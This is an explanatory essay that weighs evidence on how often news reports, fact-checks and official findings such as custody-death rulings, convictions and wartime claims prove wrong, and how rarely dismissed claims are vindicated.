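Most people learn what experts and officials believe from the news, and reporters add mistakes of their own. When researchers ask people quoted in US newspaper stories to check those stories, they find a factual error in about half. Newspapers correct about 2 percent of the flawed stories. But most of the errors are small, so these surveys cannot show how often a story's main point is wrong.

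Other researchers have compared scientific findings reported in newspapers with later evidence, which confirmed about half. This second method detects a different kind of failure, in which a reporter describes a study accurately but still misleads readers because the study was wrong.

### Asking the people in the story

The journalism researcher Mitchell Charnley introduced the accuracy survey in 1936. He clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46 percent of the articles.

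Scott Maier, a journalism professor and former reporter, used the same method in a much larger survey published in 2005. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers to people cited in them, and 68 percent replied. Respondents reported factual errors in 48 percent of the stories, according to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012), which repeated the survey in those two countries. Respondents also reported subjective errors, meaning statements that were technically correct but misleading.

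| Error | US stories | Swiss stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual** | | |
| Misquotation | 21.0% | 26.5% |
| Wrong headline | 14.7% | 26.6% |
| Wrong number | 12.9% | 12.4% |
| Misspelling | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Wrong name | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| **Subjective** | | |
| Essential information missing | 27.9% | 34.5% |
| Quotation distorted | 21.3% | 28.0% |
| Story sensationalised | 18.3% | 21.0% |

Few of these errors would count as reversals. Americans rated the factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The errors included misspellings as well as wrong headlines, which could misstate the whole story.

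Maier's survey is often cited for a higher figure, 61 percent, which includes stories with only subjective errors, as Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain in a later book chapter. They also write that error rates have been rising for decades. But Charnley counted only factual errors, so his 46 percent should be compared with Maier's 48 percent, which is almost the same.

Surveys in other countries gave similar results. Interviewees found factual errors in 60 percent of Swiss stories and 52 percent of Italian ones, though only 15 percent of the Italians replied. In Ireland, researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29 (54 percent), so the high rates are less likely to come mainly from oversensitive interviewees.

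Newer audits have measured other things. An analysis published by the Social Science Research Council compared coverage of US defence, welfare and health budgets with actual spending, and found that accuracy varied considerably between outlets. In 2025, media organisations from 18 countries checked 3,000 answers from AI assistants to questions about the news, according to the German broadcaster DW. That project measured the assistants' own errors, which are in addition to any in the original reporting.

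The results of accuracy surveys also depend on who checks the stories. Reporters often deny the errors that their interviewees report, and one researcher concluded in 1982 that many of these disputes were differences of opinion. Missed errors are a more serious problem here, because someone who misled a reporter, knowingly or not, will probably find nothing wrong with a story that repeats the claim. Americans who found errors blamed false information from a source in only 0.9 percent of cases. Such a survey would therefore miss most stories in which the reporter accurately recorded something untrue.

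### Why newspapers correct so few errors

In a study published in 2007, Maier surveyed 3,600 people cited in stories from ten daily newspapers and checked whether the newspapers corrected the errors these people found. According to Slate, about 69 percent replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers published corrections for 23 of those stories, or 1.9 percent, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2 percent of its flawed stories.

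Editors often did not know about the errors because only about one person in ten had told the newspaper, Maier wrote in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. Many who didn't thought the error was too small to matter, while others doubted that a correction would help or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. People said they had reported errors in 130 stories, and newspapers corrected only four of them, or 3 percent.

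Correction counts are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. About half of the stories in the survey contained an error, but those 23 corrections covered fewer than one story in 100. When National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy on finding and correcting mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. This roughly 20-fold increase in the monthly rate was presumably due to the policy rather than to worse reporting.

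Newspapers also tend to correct errors quickly or not at all. *An empirical cross-sectional analysis of the corrections* (Haslam, Harshman and Prasad, 2024) examined 576 corrections to 486 *New York Times* articles about COVID-19. The median delay was one day and the longest was 91 days. Evidence that overturns an accepted account often takes years to appear, so a corrections page will rarely record such reversals.

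Of the corrections about COVID-19 itself, as opposed to names or places, 55 percent concerned statements that had made the situation look too grave, and 24 percent concerned statements that had made it look too mild. Haslam and her co-authors interpret this as bias in the reporting. It could also reflect which errors readers noticed and complained about, since nobody checked the articles that *The New York Times* left uncorrected.

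### Following reported health findings

A newspaper has no reason to publish a correction if it described a study accurately and later research failed to confirm the finding. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to compare reported findings with later studies.

In *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (2012), Gonon, Konsman and colleagues checked whether findings about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) reported in newspapers held up. They identified 47 scientific papers from the 1990s that English-language newspapers had covered, selected the ten with the most coverage, and compared each with research published up to 2011. Later studies confirmed two of the ten, weakened four and refuted three. They neither confirmed nor refuted the tenth, but the team considered its conclusion very unlikely.

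The paper's title is accurate only if a weakened finding counts as false. One of the four weakened papers had reported a gene variant in 49 percent of children with ADHD and 21 percent of other children. Later meta-analyses put the figures at 23 and 17 percent. The association survived but was far weaker than newspapers had led readers to expect. If only refuted findings count as false, the failure rate was three in ten, which is a rough estimate because there were so few papers.

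Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, used a much larger sample. They started with 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor or biological marker to one of 12 conditions, including depression, Parkinson's disease and breast cancer. Newspapers had covered 156 of them. The team compared each of these with a meta-analysis of the same question:

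| Studies that newspapers covered | Number | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First study of a question | 53 | 18 (34.0%) |
| Later studies | 103 | 58 (56.3%) |
| All | 156 | 76 (48.7%) |

A study counted as confirmed if it agreed with the meta-analysis on whether an effect existed and in which direction, and if its estimate was no more than twice as large as the meta-analysis's. The 80 unconfirmed studies therefore include some that had exaggerated a real effect. But the meta-analyses included the original studies, which made agreement easier, and the team tested only the strongest association when a paper reported several. The overall rate is close to the 49.3 percent that SCORE found in the social sciences, but the tests were too different for the match to mean much.

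### Why the refutation rarely makes the news

Newspapers covered 13.1 percent of the first studies in the database and 2.4 percent of the later ones. This preference probably explains only a small part of the low confirmation rate, although Dumas-Mallet and colleagues call it a major reason. If newspapers had covered first and later studies equally often, and the confirmation rate within each group had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 49.

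The preference has a larger effect on whether readers hear that a finding has failed. Surprising positive results make news, but a refutation is usually a study that found no effect. Newspapers covered none of the 174 first studies in the database that found no effect.

Prestige also affects which studies newspapers cover. Gonon and colleagues found that the ADHD studies that newspapers covered had appeared in much more prominent journals than the related studies they ignored. Researchers at famous universities also received more coverage, perhaps because their press offices are larger. But prestige doesn't fully explain coverage. In 1999, one group reported that ADHD medication protected children against later drug abuse, and 18 newspaper articles covered the result. In 2008, the same group found no such effect and published in a more prominent journal, but got no coverage.

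Newspapers published 234 articles about the 35 first findings that meta-analyses failed to confirm. Researchers later published 398 studies that found no effect or the opposite effect, and newspapers covered only one of them. None of the three articles about that study mentioned that it contradicted the earlier claim, although two of the newspapers had reported that claim.

Only four newspaper articles told readers that one of the findings had failed. All four covered a 2009 meta-analysis that contradicted a 2003 study, which had reported that a gene made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Fifty newspaper articles had covered the original study, but none covered the 11 earlier failed attempts to repeat it. Dumas-Mallet and colleagues searched only the month after each study appeared, so they may have missed some later mentions. Even so, anyone who judged these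 35 findings by the amount of newspaper coverage would have concluded that they were well established.

### Iraq's weapons and the problem of shared sources

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003, many leading news organisations reported that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. After the invasion, US inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

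*The New York Times* reviewed its own reporting in an editors' note, *The Times and Iraq*, on 26 May 2004, and found coverage that "was not as rigorous as it should have been". Several of the stories relied on Iraqi defectors and exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. US officials who favoured an invasion often confirmed what the exiles said, but some of those officials had believed the same exiles, so their confirmation may not have been independent.

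On 8 September 2002, the lead front-page article in the *Times* reported that Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The article relied heavily on US officials. Vice President Dick Cheney cited it on television that same morning. Because the newspaper had got its information from Cheney's own administration, the two were not independent sources, though they could seem so to a viewer. Some government experts thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, but the *Times* didn't report doubts until five days later, on an inside page. Its editors acknowledged that alarming stories had tended to get prominent space, while follow-ups that questioned them were sometimes buried. Newspapers treated health findings in much the same way.

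Some reporters questioned the evidence before the war, especially at the newspaper group Knight Ridder, where they spoke to lower-level government officials who doubted it. The case shows that many outlets can make the same mistake together, but it can't be used to estimate how often the press as a whole gets a major story wrong, because people remember it as a famous failure.

When several outlets report a claim, the number of separate origins matters much more as evidence than the number of articles. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true, and an outlet that investigates it is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. If five outlets investigate independently and all report it, the likelihood ratio is 3 to the fifth power, or 243, and the probability rises to about 96 percent. If all five rely on one source and do no checking of their own, the ratio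 is only 3, and the probability rises to 25 percent. Most real cases fall between these two, because outlets usually do some checking.

Shared sources also spread more ordinary errors. Porlezza and colleagues describe German research from 1999 which found that about 90 percent of news agency items were correct, but that newspapers repeated the wrong ones without correcting them. Scientific papers can spread errors in the same way. Gonon, Bezard and Boraud (2011), in *Misrepresentation of Neuroscience Data Might Give Rise to Misleading Conclusions*, examined 61 media articles about two ADHD papers whose stated conclusions did not match their own results. Only one article described the results properly and questioned the conclusion. The other 60 added almost no evidence that the conclusion was right.

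### How often fact-checkers change a verdict

Fact-checkers often decide whether the public sees a claim as dismissed, but there is no good estimate of how often they later change a verdict of "false". Verdicts do change, as when PolitiFact withdrew a 2020 fact check on the origin of COVID-19, but nobody seems to have rechecked a random sample of old verdicts.

The closest substitute is a count of published corrections. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) found that 62 members of a European fact-checking network had published 1,555 corrections and about 156,000 fact checks, or about one correction per 100 fact checks. In a random sample of 299 corrections from 2024 and 2025, most were typographical changes or updates that left the conclusion unchanged, but 56 (18.7 percent) changed the verdict or the method behind it.

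If that share applies to all the corrections, fact-checkers made a change of this kind to about 2 in every 1,000 fact checks. That matches the rate of serious mistakes only if they found and corrected every one. If they corrected only one in 50, roughly the rate at which the newspapers Maier studied corrected factual errors, about 9 percent of their fact checks would contain a serious mistake. There is no evidence that fact-checkers are that negligent, but the count of corrections cannot rule it out.

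The organisations also differ too much for an average to be very informative. Nineteen of the 62 published no corrections between January 2024 and October 2025, even though nearly all had a corrections policy. And the 62 are a small part of the field, as Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active projects.

Another way to test fact-checkers is to see whether they agree. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared verdicts from 2016 to 2022 by Snopes and PolitiFact, two large American fact-checkers. Of 749 matching claims, 228 had different ratings, mostly because the two organisations use different scales or had checked slightly different claims. Only one pair of verdicts truly contradicted each other.

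In 13 other cases, Snopes rated a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact rated it "false", which Lee and colleagues attribute to timing. One was the rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes called it unproven on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact called it false three days later. The distinction is useful when judging a dismissed claim, because "unproven", unlike "false", means the claim could still be true.

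The high agreement is some evidence that the verdicts are reliable, since careless checkers would disagree more often. But both organisations may consult the same experts and official records, and PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the Snopes fact check. If a shared source was wrong, both verdicts would be wrong, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

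## How often do official accounts fail when records are opened or cases re-examined?

Fact-checkers and reporters rely heavily on official records, which can be wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often newly opened government files contradict what officials told the public, and the known examples are mostly famous failures. Outsiders have produced better figures for a few kinds of official finding, such as criminal convictions and rulings on how someone died, by rechecking a defined group of cases. The failure rates they found run from about 4 percent to about half, partly because the cases were chosen for different reasons. Among people who ask the official review body for England, Wales and Northern Ireland to reopen their criminal cases, about 2 percent eventually win in court.

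### How secret files become public

US officials can classify a document, which limits access to people with a security clearance. Under a 2009 executive order, most classified documents should become public automatically after 10 to 25 years (Kiger, 2022, *6 Startling Revelations from Declassified U.S. Government Documents*). Agencies can keep some information secret indefinitely, such as the names of informants and the designs of nuclear weapons. In 2017, federal agencies reviewed 83.8 million documents and declassified 46 million, or 55 percent. Researchers can request particular files under the Freedom of Information Act, Congress can order a release, and a president can declassify almost anything at will.

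Reviewers often disagree about which parts of a document should stay secret. The National Security Archive (2019), a research group that collects declassified files, compared different releases of the same documents. One was a US government memo on whether the killings in Rwanda amounted to genocide. The public could read all of it in 2001. In 2003 a State Department reviewer withheld the last paragraph on national security grounds. Another reviewer restored it in 2007 but removed a passage expressing doubt about the size of the death toll. In 2012 a presidential library restored that passage and withheld the last paragraph again.

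*The Declassification Engine* (Connelly, 2023), a history of US secrecy, cites a 2006 report on a secret programme in which intelligence agencies reclassified historical records that had already been open to the public.

The files that people can read are a biased sample of what governments know. Agencies hold back the most sensitive material, which probably hides some contradictions of official accounts. Researchers tend to request files on events they already find suspicious, and journalists write about the surprising ones, so the files that people discuss probably contradict official accounts more often than other files do. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

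### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the US destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and another destroyer reported a second attack. Within hours the commander on the scene warned that bad weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports. President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless announced the second attack on television and ordered air strikes. On 7 August Congress authorised him to use force in Southeast Asia, with only two senators voting against.

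Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), found that the second attack never happened. The agency, which intercepts foreign communications, declassified his internal study in 2005. It reported that NSA staff had misread some North Vietnamese messages and left most of the contrary evidence out of their reports. According to Kiger, officials with doubts had kept quiet because they knew that Johnson would not tolerate uncertainty that could undermine his position.

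The official account lasted 41 years if we count until the NSA released its study, but many people had stopped believing it long before then, and a Senate committee had questioned it in 1968. A sceptic who said in 1964 that the whole incident was invented would also have been wrong, because the first attack was real.

### The Katyn massacre

In the spring of 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them army officers. In April 1943 Germany announced that its troops had found mass graves in the Katyn forest, near Smolensk. The Soviet government replied that the Germans had shot the men in 1941, after invading the area. A Soviet commission endorsed this account in 1944, and Soviet prosecutors at Nuremberg accused German leaders of the killings, but the judges left the accusation out of their verdict.

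The Soviet account was weak from the start, because the letters, diaries and newspapers found on the bodies stopped in the spring of 1940, when the Soviet Union still controlled the forest. In 1943 a British diplomat, Owen O'Malley, told his government in a secret report that the evidence pointed to the Soviets, but Britain did not want to offend a wartime ally. A committee of the US House of Representatives publicly blamed the Soviet Union in 1952. Moscow admitted responsibility only in 1990, and in 1992 Russia released the 1940 order that Stalin had signed.

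Germany had an obvious motive to lie about Katyn and was itself murdering people on a vast scale, so anyone who judged its accusation by the source alone would have dismissed it. The Soviet government had just as strong a motive to lie. The physical evidence was a much better guide to which account was true than either government's reputation.

In both cases, outsiders had good evidence against the official account decades before the decisive file appeared, and the files mainly ended disputes that were already well advanced. Two famous cases cannot show how common this pattern is, but if it is common, the continued secrecy of relevant files adds little support to a dismissed claim that has no independent evidence.

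### Files that leaders choose to release

Governments can also mislead people by publishing real documents. In *Spinning Secrets*, Dudding calls this selective declassification, in which leaders release documents that serve a political goal and keep contradictory ones secret. One of her examples is the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The classified version concluded that Saddam Hussein had such weapons but recorded a dissent. Days before Congress voted on authorising war, the Bush administration published a summary that left out all dissents and exaggerated the conclusions. The public could not see the full estimate until 2004, and even then reviewers had blacked out much of it.

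Dudding finds similar selectivity under the next two presidents. The Obama administration released papers from Osama bin Laden's house that fitted its view that he was still an important leader when US forces killed him. President Trump ordered the partial release of a surveillance warrant against a former campaign adviser to discredit the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election.

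Selective publication can make a genuine document worthless as evidence. Suppose a government holds ten reports on whether another country has a certain weapon. If the country has it, seven of the reports will support that claim, and if it does not, three will. A report drawn at random is about 2.3 times as likely to support the claim if it is true than if it is false (7 divided by 3). But a government that picks which report to publish can find a supporting one in either case. The published report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

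### What large releases changed

In March 2025 the US National Archives published tens of thousands of pages about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. Many of the documents had been public for years with passages blacked out. Historians learned more about how the CIA operated abroad, but the new pages did not overturn the finding that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy.

In January 2026 the US Justice Department published more than three million pages from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after Congress passed a law requiring their release. The department warned that some of the material might be fake, because it included relevant items that the public had sent to the FBI. Such tips are not official findings, so they cannot count as a reversal, or as support for a dismissed claim, until someone has checked them.

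The number of pages in a release is therefore a poor measure of how many official accounts have failed. Many revelations also concern things the government had never mentioned. Of the six in Kiger's article, which include an army plan for a base on the Moon, only the one about the Gulf of Tonkin concerns an event that officials reported but that did not happen.

No study appears to have measured what share of the official accounts that released files could contradict were in fact contradicted. To measure this, researchers would have to start with the public statements instead of the files. They could draw a random sample of a government's factual claims about, say, military incidents between 1960 and 1975, and write down what each claim asserted before opening any records. They would then need access to all the relevant files, including those still secret, because otherwise the result would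 again depend on what agencies had chosen to release. They would have to report how many claims the files confirmed, contradicted or did not address, and separate false statements from omissions.

### Deaths in custody in Maryland

Some official findings are easier to recheck because each has its own case file. When someone dies unexpectedly in the United States, a medical examiner usually decides the cause of death and its "manner": natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Homicide here means that another person's deliberate act led to the death, whether or not that person intended to kill or committed a crime.

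The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published an audit of such rulings by the state's medical examiner. The audit began after David Fowler, who led the examiner's office from 2003 to 2019, testified for the defence in the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd. Fowler said the manner of Floyd's death was undetermined. More than 450 medical experts signed a letter condemning his testimony and demanding a review of deaths in custody during his tenure.

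The audit's designers started with 1,313 deaths in custody from those years. They searched the records for words associated with physical restraint, examined 139 complete files, and kept the 87 cases in which someone had collapsed or died unexpectedly during or soon after restraint. They then removed the examiner's conclusions and any sign of the dead person's race. Twelve forensic pathologists from the United States and abroad reviewed the files, three to each case. If the three disagreed on the manner of death, they met to try to reach agreement.

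| Examiner's ruling | Cases | Reviewers agreed: homicide | Accident | Natural | Undetermined | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 59 | 29 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 11 |

The reviewers settled on a different ruling in 44 cases, or 51 percent. In 36 of these, they agreed that the death was a homicide when the examiner had not ruled it one. They upheld all 12 of the examiner's homicide rulings, so if the examiner made errors, most were failures to rule a death a homicide.

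Whether 51 percent is a reversal rate depends on how one treats rulings of "undetermined", which leave open whether a death was a homicide. The examiner's office gave a definite answer in 28 cases, and the reviewers settled on a different one in 9 of them (32 percent). After seeing the official rulings, the reviewers also judged whether each was reasonable. All three called the ruling on manner of death unreasonable in 14 of the 87 cases (16 percent), and at least two did so in 38 (44 percent).

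Each case had three reviewers, who independently reached the same answer in only 38 of the 87. One reviewer chose "undetermined" for 10 of 23 cases, while another, who also reviewed 23, never chose it. According to the professional guide they used, there is often no right or wrong answer when experts disagree about the manner of death. A second panel would probably have disagreed with the first in some cases, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the 44, because the pattern was one-sided.

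Many of the rulings depended on the same theory. In 42 cases the examiner's statement of the cause of death mentioned "excited delirium" (a supposed state of extreme agitation that could kill) or something similar. The reviewers judged 25 of these deaths to be homicides, while the examiners had judged only one to be. The National Association of Medical Examiners stopped supporting the diagnosis in 2023. Some important research on the dangers of restraining people face down also appeared after the period the audit covered, so the examiners had less evidence than the reviewers. Mistakes in these rulings were not independent, because the argument for many of them weakened when the theory lost its standing.

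The audit also tested for bias in favour of the police. Where the reviewers agreed with one another, they disagreed with the examiner in 38 of the 58 cases (66 percent) in which police had restrained the person, and in 6 of the 16 cases (38 percent) in which someone else had. The reviewers could tell from the files whether police were involved, and the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is some reason to expect more errors where an official account protects other officials.

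The choice of cases pushes the rate up, because experts had publicly accused this office and the designers picked the kind of death for which they suspected problems. If every other ruling on the original 1,313 deaths in custody was correct, only 3.4 percent of the 1,313 rulings would be wrong. There was much less selection among restraint deaths, because the designers tried to include every case that met their criteria, whether or not the ruling looked doubtful.

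A count of formal changes alone would have included none of the cases with the most serious new findings. The attorney general's office is reviewing the 36 deaths above and five more that two of the three reviewers considered homicides. As of July 2026, the medical examiner had not changed the ruling in any of the 41, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General Announces Process for Notifying Families* (2026). Prosecutors must meet a much higher standard of proof than the reviewers did. In August 2026 they declined to reopen the case of Mary Croker, who died in 2010 after police held her face down, because they found too little evidence to prove a crime.

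### Old convictions and new DNA tests

Virginia re-examined a group of convictions that had not been selected for doubtful verdicts. Its state laboratory had kept biological samples in case files from 1973 to 1987, before courts used DNA evidence. After tests on some of the samples cleared several men, the state decided to test the rest. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, then funded an Urban Institute study of the results from 634 homicide and sexual assault cases involving 715 convicted people.

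*Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) sorted DNA test results by whether they implicated the convicted person, excluded that person as the source of the DNA, or were inconclusive. An exclusion did not always suggest innocence, since the DNA might have come from someone unconnected with the crime, so the study separated out the exclusions that supported exoneration. The tests supported the exoneration of at least 38 people, or about 5 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Study* (2012). Earlier estimates of the wrongful conviction rate had been 3 percent or less.

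Most of those people had been convicted of sexual assault, where DNA is most informative. According to Brown Watch's *A Fair Trial?*, the tests supported innocence in 33 of 422 sexual assault convictions, or 8 percent. Only 227 of those convictions had a usable test result, and 33 is 15 percent of that smaller group. The 8 percent rate assumes that every conviction with an unclear test was correct, while the 15 percent rate assumes that those convictions were wrong as often as the rest.

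DNA tests alone could not settle every case, because the laboratory files left out much of the other evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Studies* (2012) notes that the team thought the missing evidence would rarely restore the case for guilt. To check, the Urban Institute reviewed files on the same convictions from more than 50 Virginia courts. *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017) found that the DNA supported a claim of wrongful conviction in 12.6 percent of the cases with a usable profile. For convictions that involved a sexual assault, including those without a clear test result, the researchers estimated a rate of 11.6 percent, according to Prison Legal News' *Study Finds Wrongful Convictions in 11.6 Percent of Sexual Assault Cases* (2018).

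These figures are unusually good estimates for the convictions they cover because the samples survived for reasons unrelated to doubts about the verdicts. They probably overstate the error rate in similar cases today, since police can now use DNA to rule out suspects before trial. They are also a poor guide to error rates for crimes such as fraud or burglary, in which victims seldom have to identify a stranger who attacked them.

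### Wrongful death sentences

Researchers can use exonerations to estimate how often people sentenced to death were wrongly convicted, because lawyers and courts examine these cases closely. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, followed all 7,482 people whom US courts sentenced to death from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated.

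That share underestimates the rate of wrongful convictions. Many prisoners leave death row because a court reduces the sentence to life in prison, and lawyers then tend to give their cases much less attention. The team therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients drop out of a study. They considered only the people still under threat of execution at each point in time, then combined the results.

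Suppose that courts sentence 1,000 people to death and exonerate 2 percent of them in the first decade. Half of the remaining 980 then have their sentences reduced, and nobody looks at their cases again. In the second decade, courts exonerate another 2 percent of the 490 still on death row, or about 10 people. Courts have then exonerated about 30 people, or 3 percent of the original group. But someone whose sentence was not reduced had about a 4 percent chance of exoneration over the two decades (1 − 0.98 × 0.98).

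On the real data, the method gave an exoneration rate of 4.1 percent after 21 years, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.2 percent. Gross and colleagues call this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, because some innocent prisoners never prove it, even with a lawyer's help. A few of the exonerated may have been guilty, which would make the estimate too high, but the team argued that such cases are much rarer.

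The study began with every death sentence in the period, not a selection of doubtful cases. But murders that lead to a death sentence are not typical crimes. Police are under great pressure to solve them, which may produce more errors, while courts examine the evidence more carefully than in most trials.

### Air strikes in Iraq

Sometimes an official figure is wrong because nobody looked for the missing cases. In 2017 the US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State group acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. For *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in *The New York Times Magazine*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and officials, and compared what they found with satellite images and military data. They tried to identify every strike in three areas and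 counted 103. About one in five of these had killed civilians, a rate 31 times the official one.

The journalists' choice of areas probably raised their rate, because all three areas included populated places, whereas the national total also included strikes on open country. Relatives might also describe a dead fighter as a civilian. But some families had fled or died, so the journalists may have missed some deaths.

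Chance alone cannot explain the gap. If 20 of the 103 strikes killed civilians, and the 103 were a random sample, the true rate would lie between about 13 and 28 percent. Even 13 percent is 20 times the coalition's figure. The official rate could be right for the whole country only if the three areas were very unusual.

The coalition generally counted only deaths that someone had reported and its own staff had judged credible, much as newspapers correct only the errors they hear about. It had not investigated each of the other 13,900 or so strikes to confirm that no civilian died. The survey therefore contradicts the coalition's total much more directly than it contradicts any individual finding. An official number that depends on complaints should carry little weight against a careful count on the ground.

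### How often rejected appeals succeed

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) provides a rare count of people whose claims the authorities had already rejected, whereas the studies so far show how often official findings fail. Since 1997 this public body has investigated possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Applicants should normally have lost an appeal first. The CCRC refers a case to an appeal court for a decision if it sees a "real possibility" that the court would overturn the conviction or reduce the sentence, usually because of new evidence or a new argument.

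The Criminal Cases Review Commission publishes its cumulative totals in *Facts and figures* and the latest year's totals in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). Scotland's separate commission publishes *Case Statistics*.

| Commission and period | Cases completed | Referred to a court | Successful appeals | Successes per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRC, April 1997 to September 2024 | 31,219 | 848 | 590 | 1.9 |
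| CCRC, April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,463 | 45 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Scotland, April 1999 to March 2022 | 2,846 | 149 | 88 | 3.1 |

The single-year rate is approximate because courts often don't hear a case in the same year the CCRC refers it.

About 2 in 100 applications to the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) end in a successful appeal, but many of the rest never receive a full investigation. In 2025–26, 41 percent of applicants had not yet used their normal right of appeal, and the CCRC can take such cases only in exceptional circumstances. It referred for appeal 6.8 percent of the 665 cases it closed after a detailed review. If about 71 percent of those referrals succeed, as with earlier ones, nearly 5 percent of the cases reviewed in detail will end in a successful appeal.

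A successful appeal does not always mean that the original verdict was wrong. In Scotland, 47 of the 88 successful appeals changed only the sentence. The other 41 concerned convictions, which is 1.4 percent of all completed cases. An English court can overturn a conviction as unsafe without proof that the defendant was innocent.

The rate is probably higher among applicants than among convicted people in general, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to apply. But guilty prisoners can easily apply too. The legal test lowers the rate, because the CCRC has to predict what a court would do, and an innocent applicant with no new evidence will usually fail. Fewer than 7 percent of applicants in 2025–26 had a lawyer to help them find any.

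The CCRC has also missed cases it should have caught. Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape he did not commit. By 2007 tests had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing, but the CCRC twice rejected his applications before referring the case in 2023. According to The Independent, an official review found that the CCRC's failures may have kept him in prison for up to ten years longer. The CCRC's chair, Vera Baird, has accepted that it might have missed "other equally problematic cases", The Justice Gap reported.

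The CCRC's count of successful appeals omits some vindicated defendants. In 2024, for example, Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions of people who had run local post offices. Prosecutors had relied on Horizon, an accounting system that wrongly showed money missing. Because the same faulty system supplied the evidence in case after case, the convictions were not independent of one another.

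In early 2026, inspectors from another public body examined 60 of the CCRC's cases and found that its staff had reached sound conclusions in all of them. This is reassuring, but even if the inspectors drew the cases at random and judged each one correctly, finding no errors in 60 cases is compatible with an error rate of nearly 5 percent. An error rate that high across the roughly 30,000 applications that the CCRC had closed without a referral by September 2024 would mean about 1,500 mistaken rejections, more than twice the number of successful appeals.

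In a larger check that began after the Malkinson case, the CCRC is re-examining its old files on people convicted of rape or murder before 2016. It identified 5,695 cases and excluded 55 percent because the offender's identity was not in dispute. By March 2026 it had assessed 728 of the remaining 2,553 and made further inquiries in 69. Only three had produced new forensic evidence, and some of that evidence supported the original conviction.

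## How often does a dismissed claim turn out to be right?

Dismissed claims are harder to count than accepted ones, because hardly anyone keeps a list of them. The Criminal Cases Review Commission records every application it receives, which is how it knows that about 2 in 100 succeed. Scientists and officials reject most ideas without recording them, and people later remember mainly the ones that proved right.

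### Lists of vindicated mavericks

People who defend a rejected idea often cite scientists whose colleagues mocked them and who later proved right. A list of such people doesn't show how often rejected ideas turn out to be right, because it leaves out everyone whose rejected idea was wrong. A list of 20 scientists would look the same whether experts had rejected 40 ideas and half were right, or had rejected 20,000 and only one in 1,000 was right.

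Such lists can also exaggerate how strongly claims were rejected. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a 2017 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list. He thought two of the entries were basically right: geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for arguing that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington State, and astronomers ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space for about thirty years.

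Alexander gave half a point each to two others. Arthur Eddington attacked Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's work on black holes in 1935, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported it. Ernst Chladni's theory of meteorites was well regarded within about ten years. The other six did not fit. For example, Svante Arrhenius's examiners doubted his thesis on charged particles in solutions, but leading chemists competed to work with him. The list's compiler had conceded that nobody ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson.

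That makes three points out of ten. Alexander guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty. He relied partly on short biographies, which may leave out early hostility, and the list's compiler published a reply. The ten-year average also covers only people who won recognition, so it leaves out any scientist whose correct idea is still rejected.

Alexander misjudged which claims experts dismissed. In about 2009 he believed that published findings were unreliable and that scientists were ignoring the problem. A later poll in *Nature* found that 90 percent of scientists thought there was a reproducibility crisis and 3 percent thought there was not. A claim can look dismissed to an outsider when many experts already accept it, and counting such claims would overstate how often dismissed claims turn out to be right.

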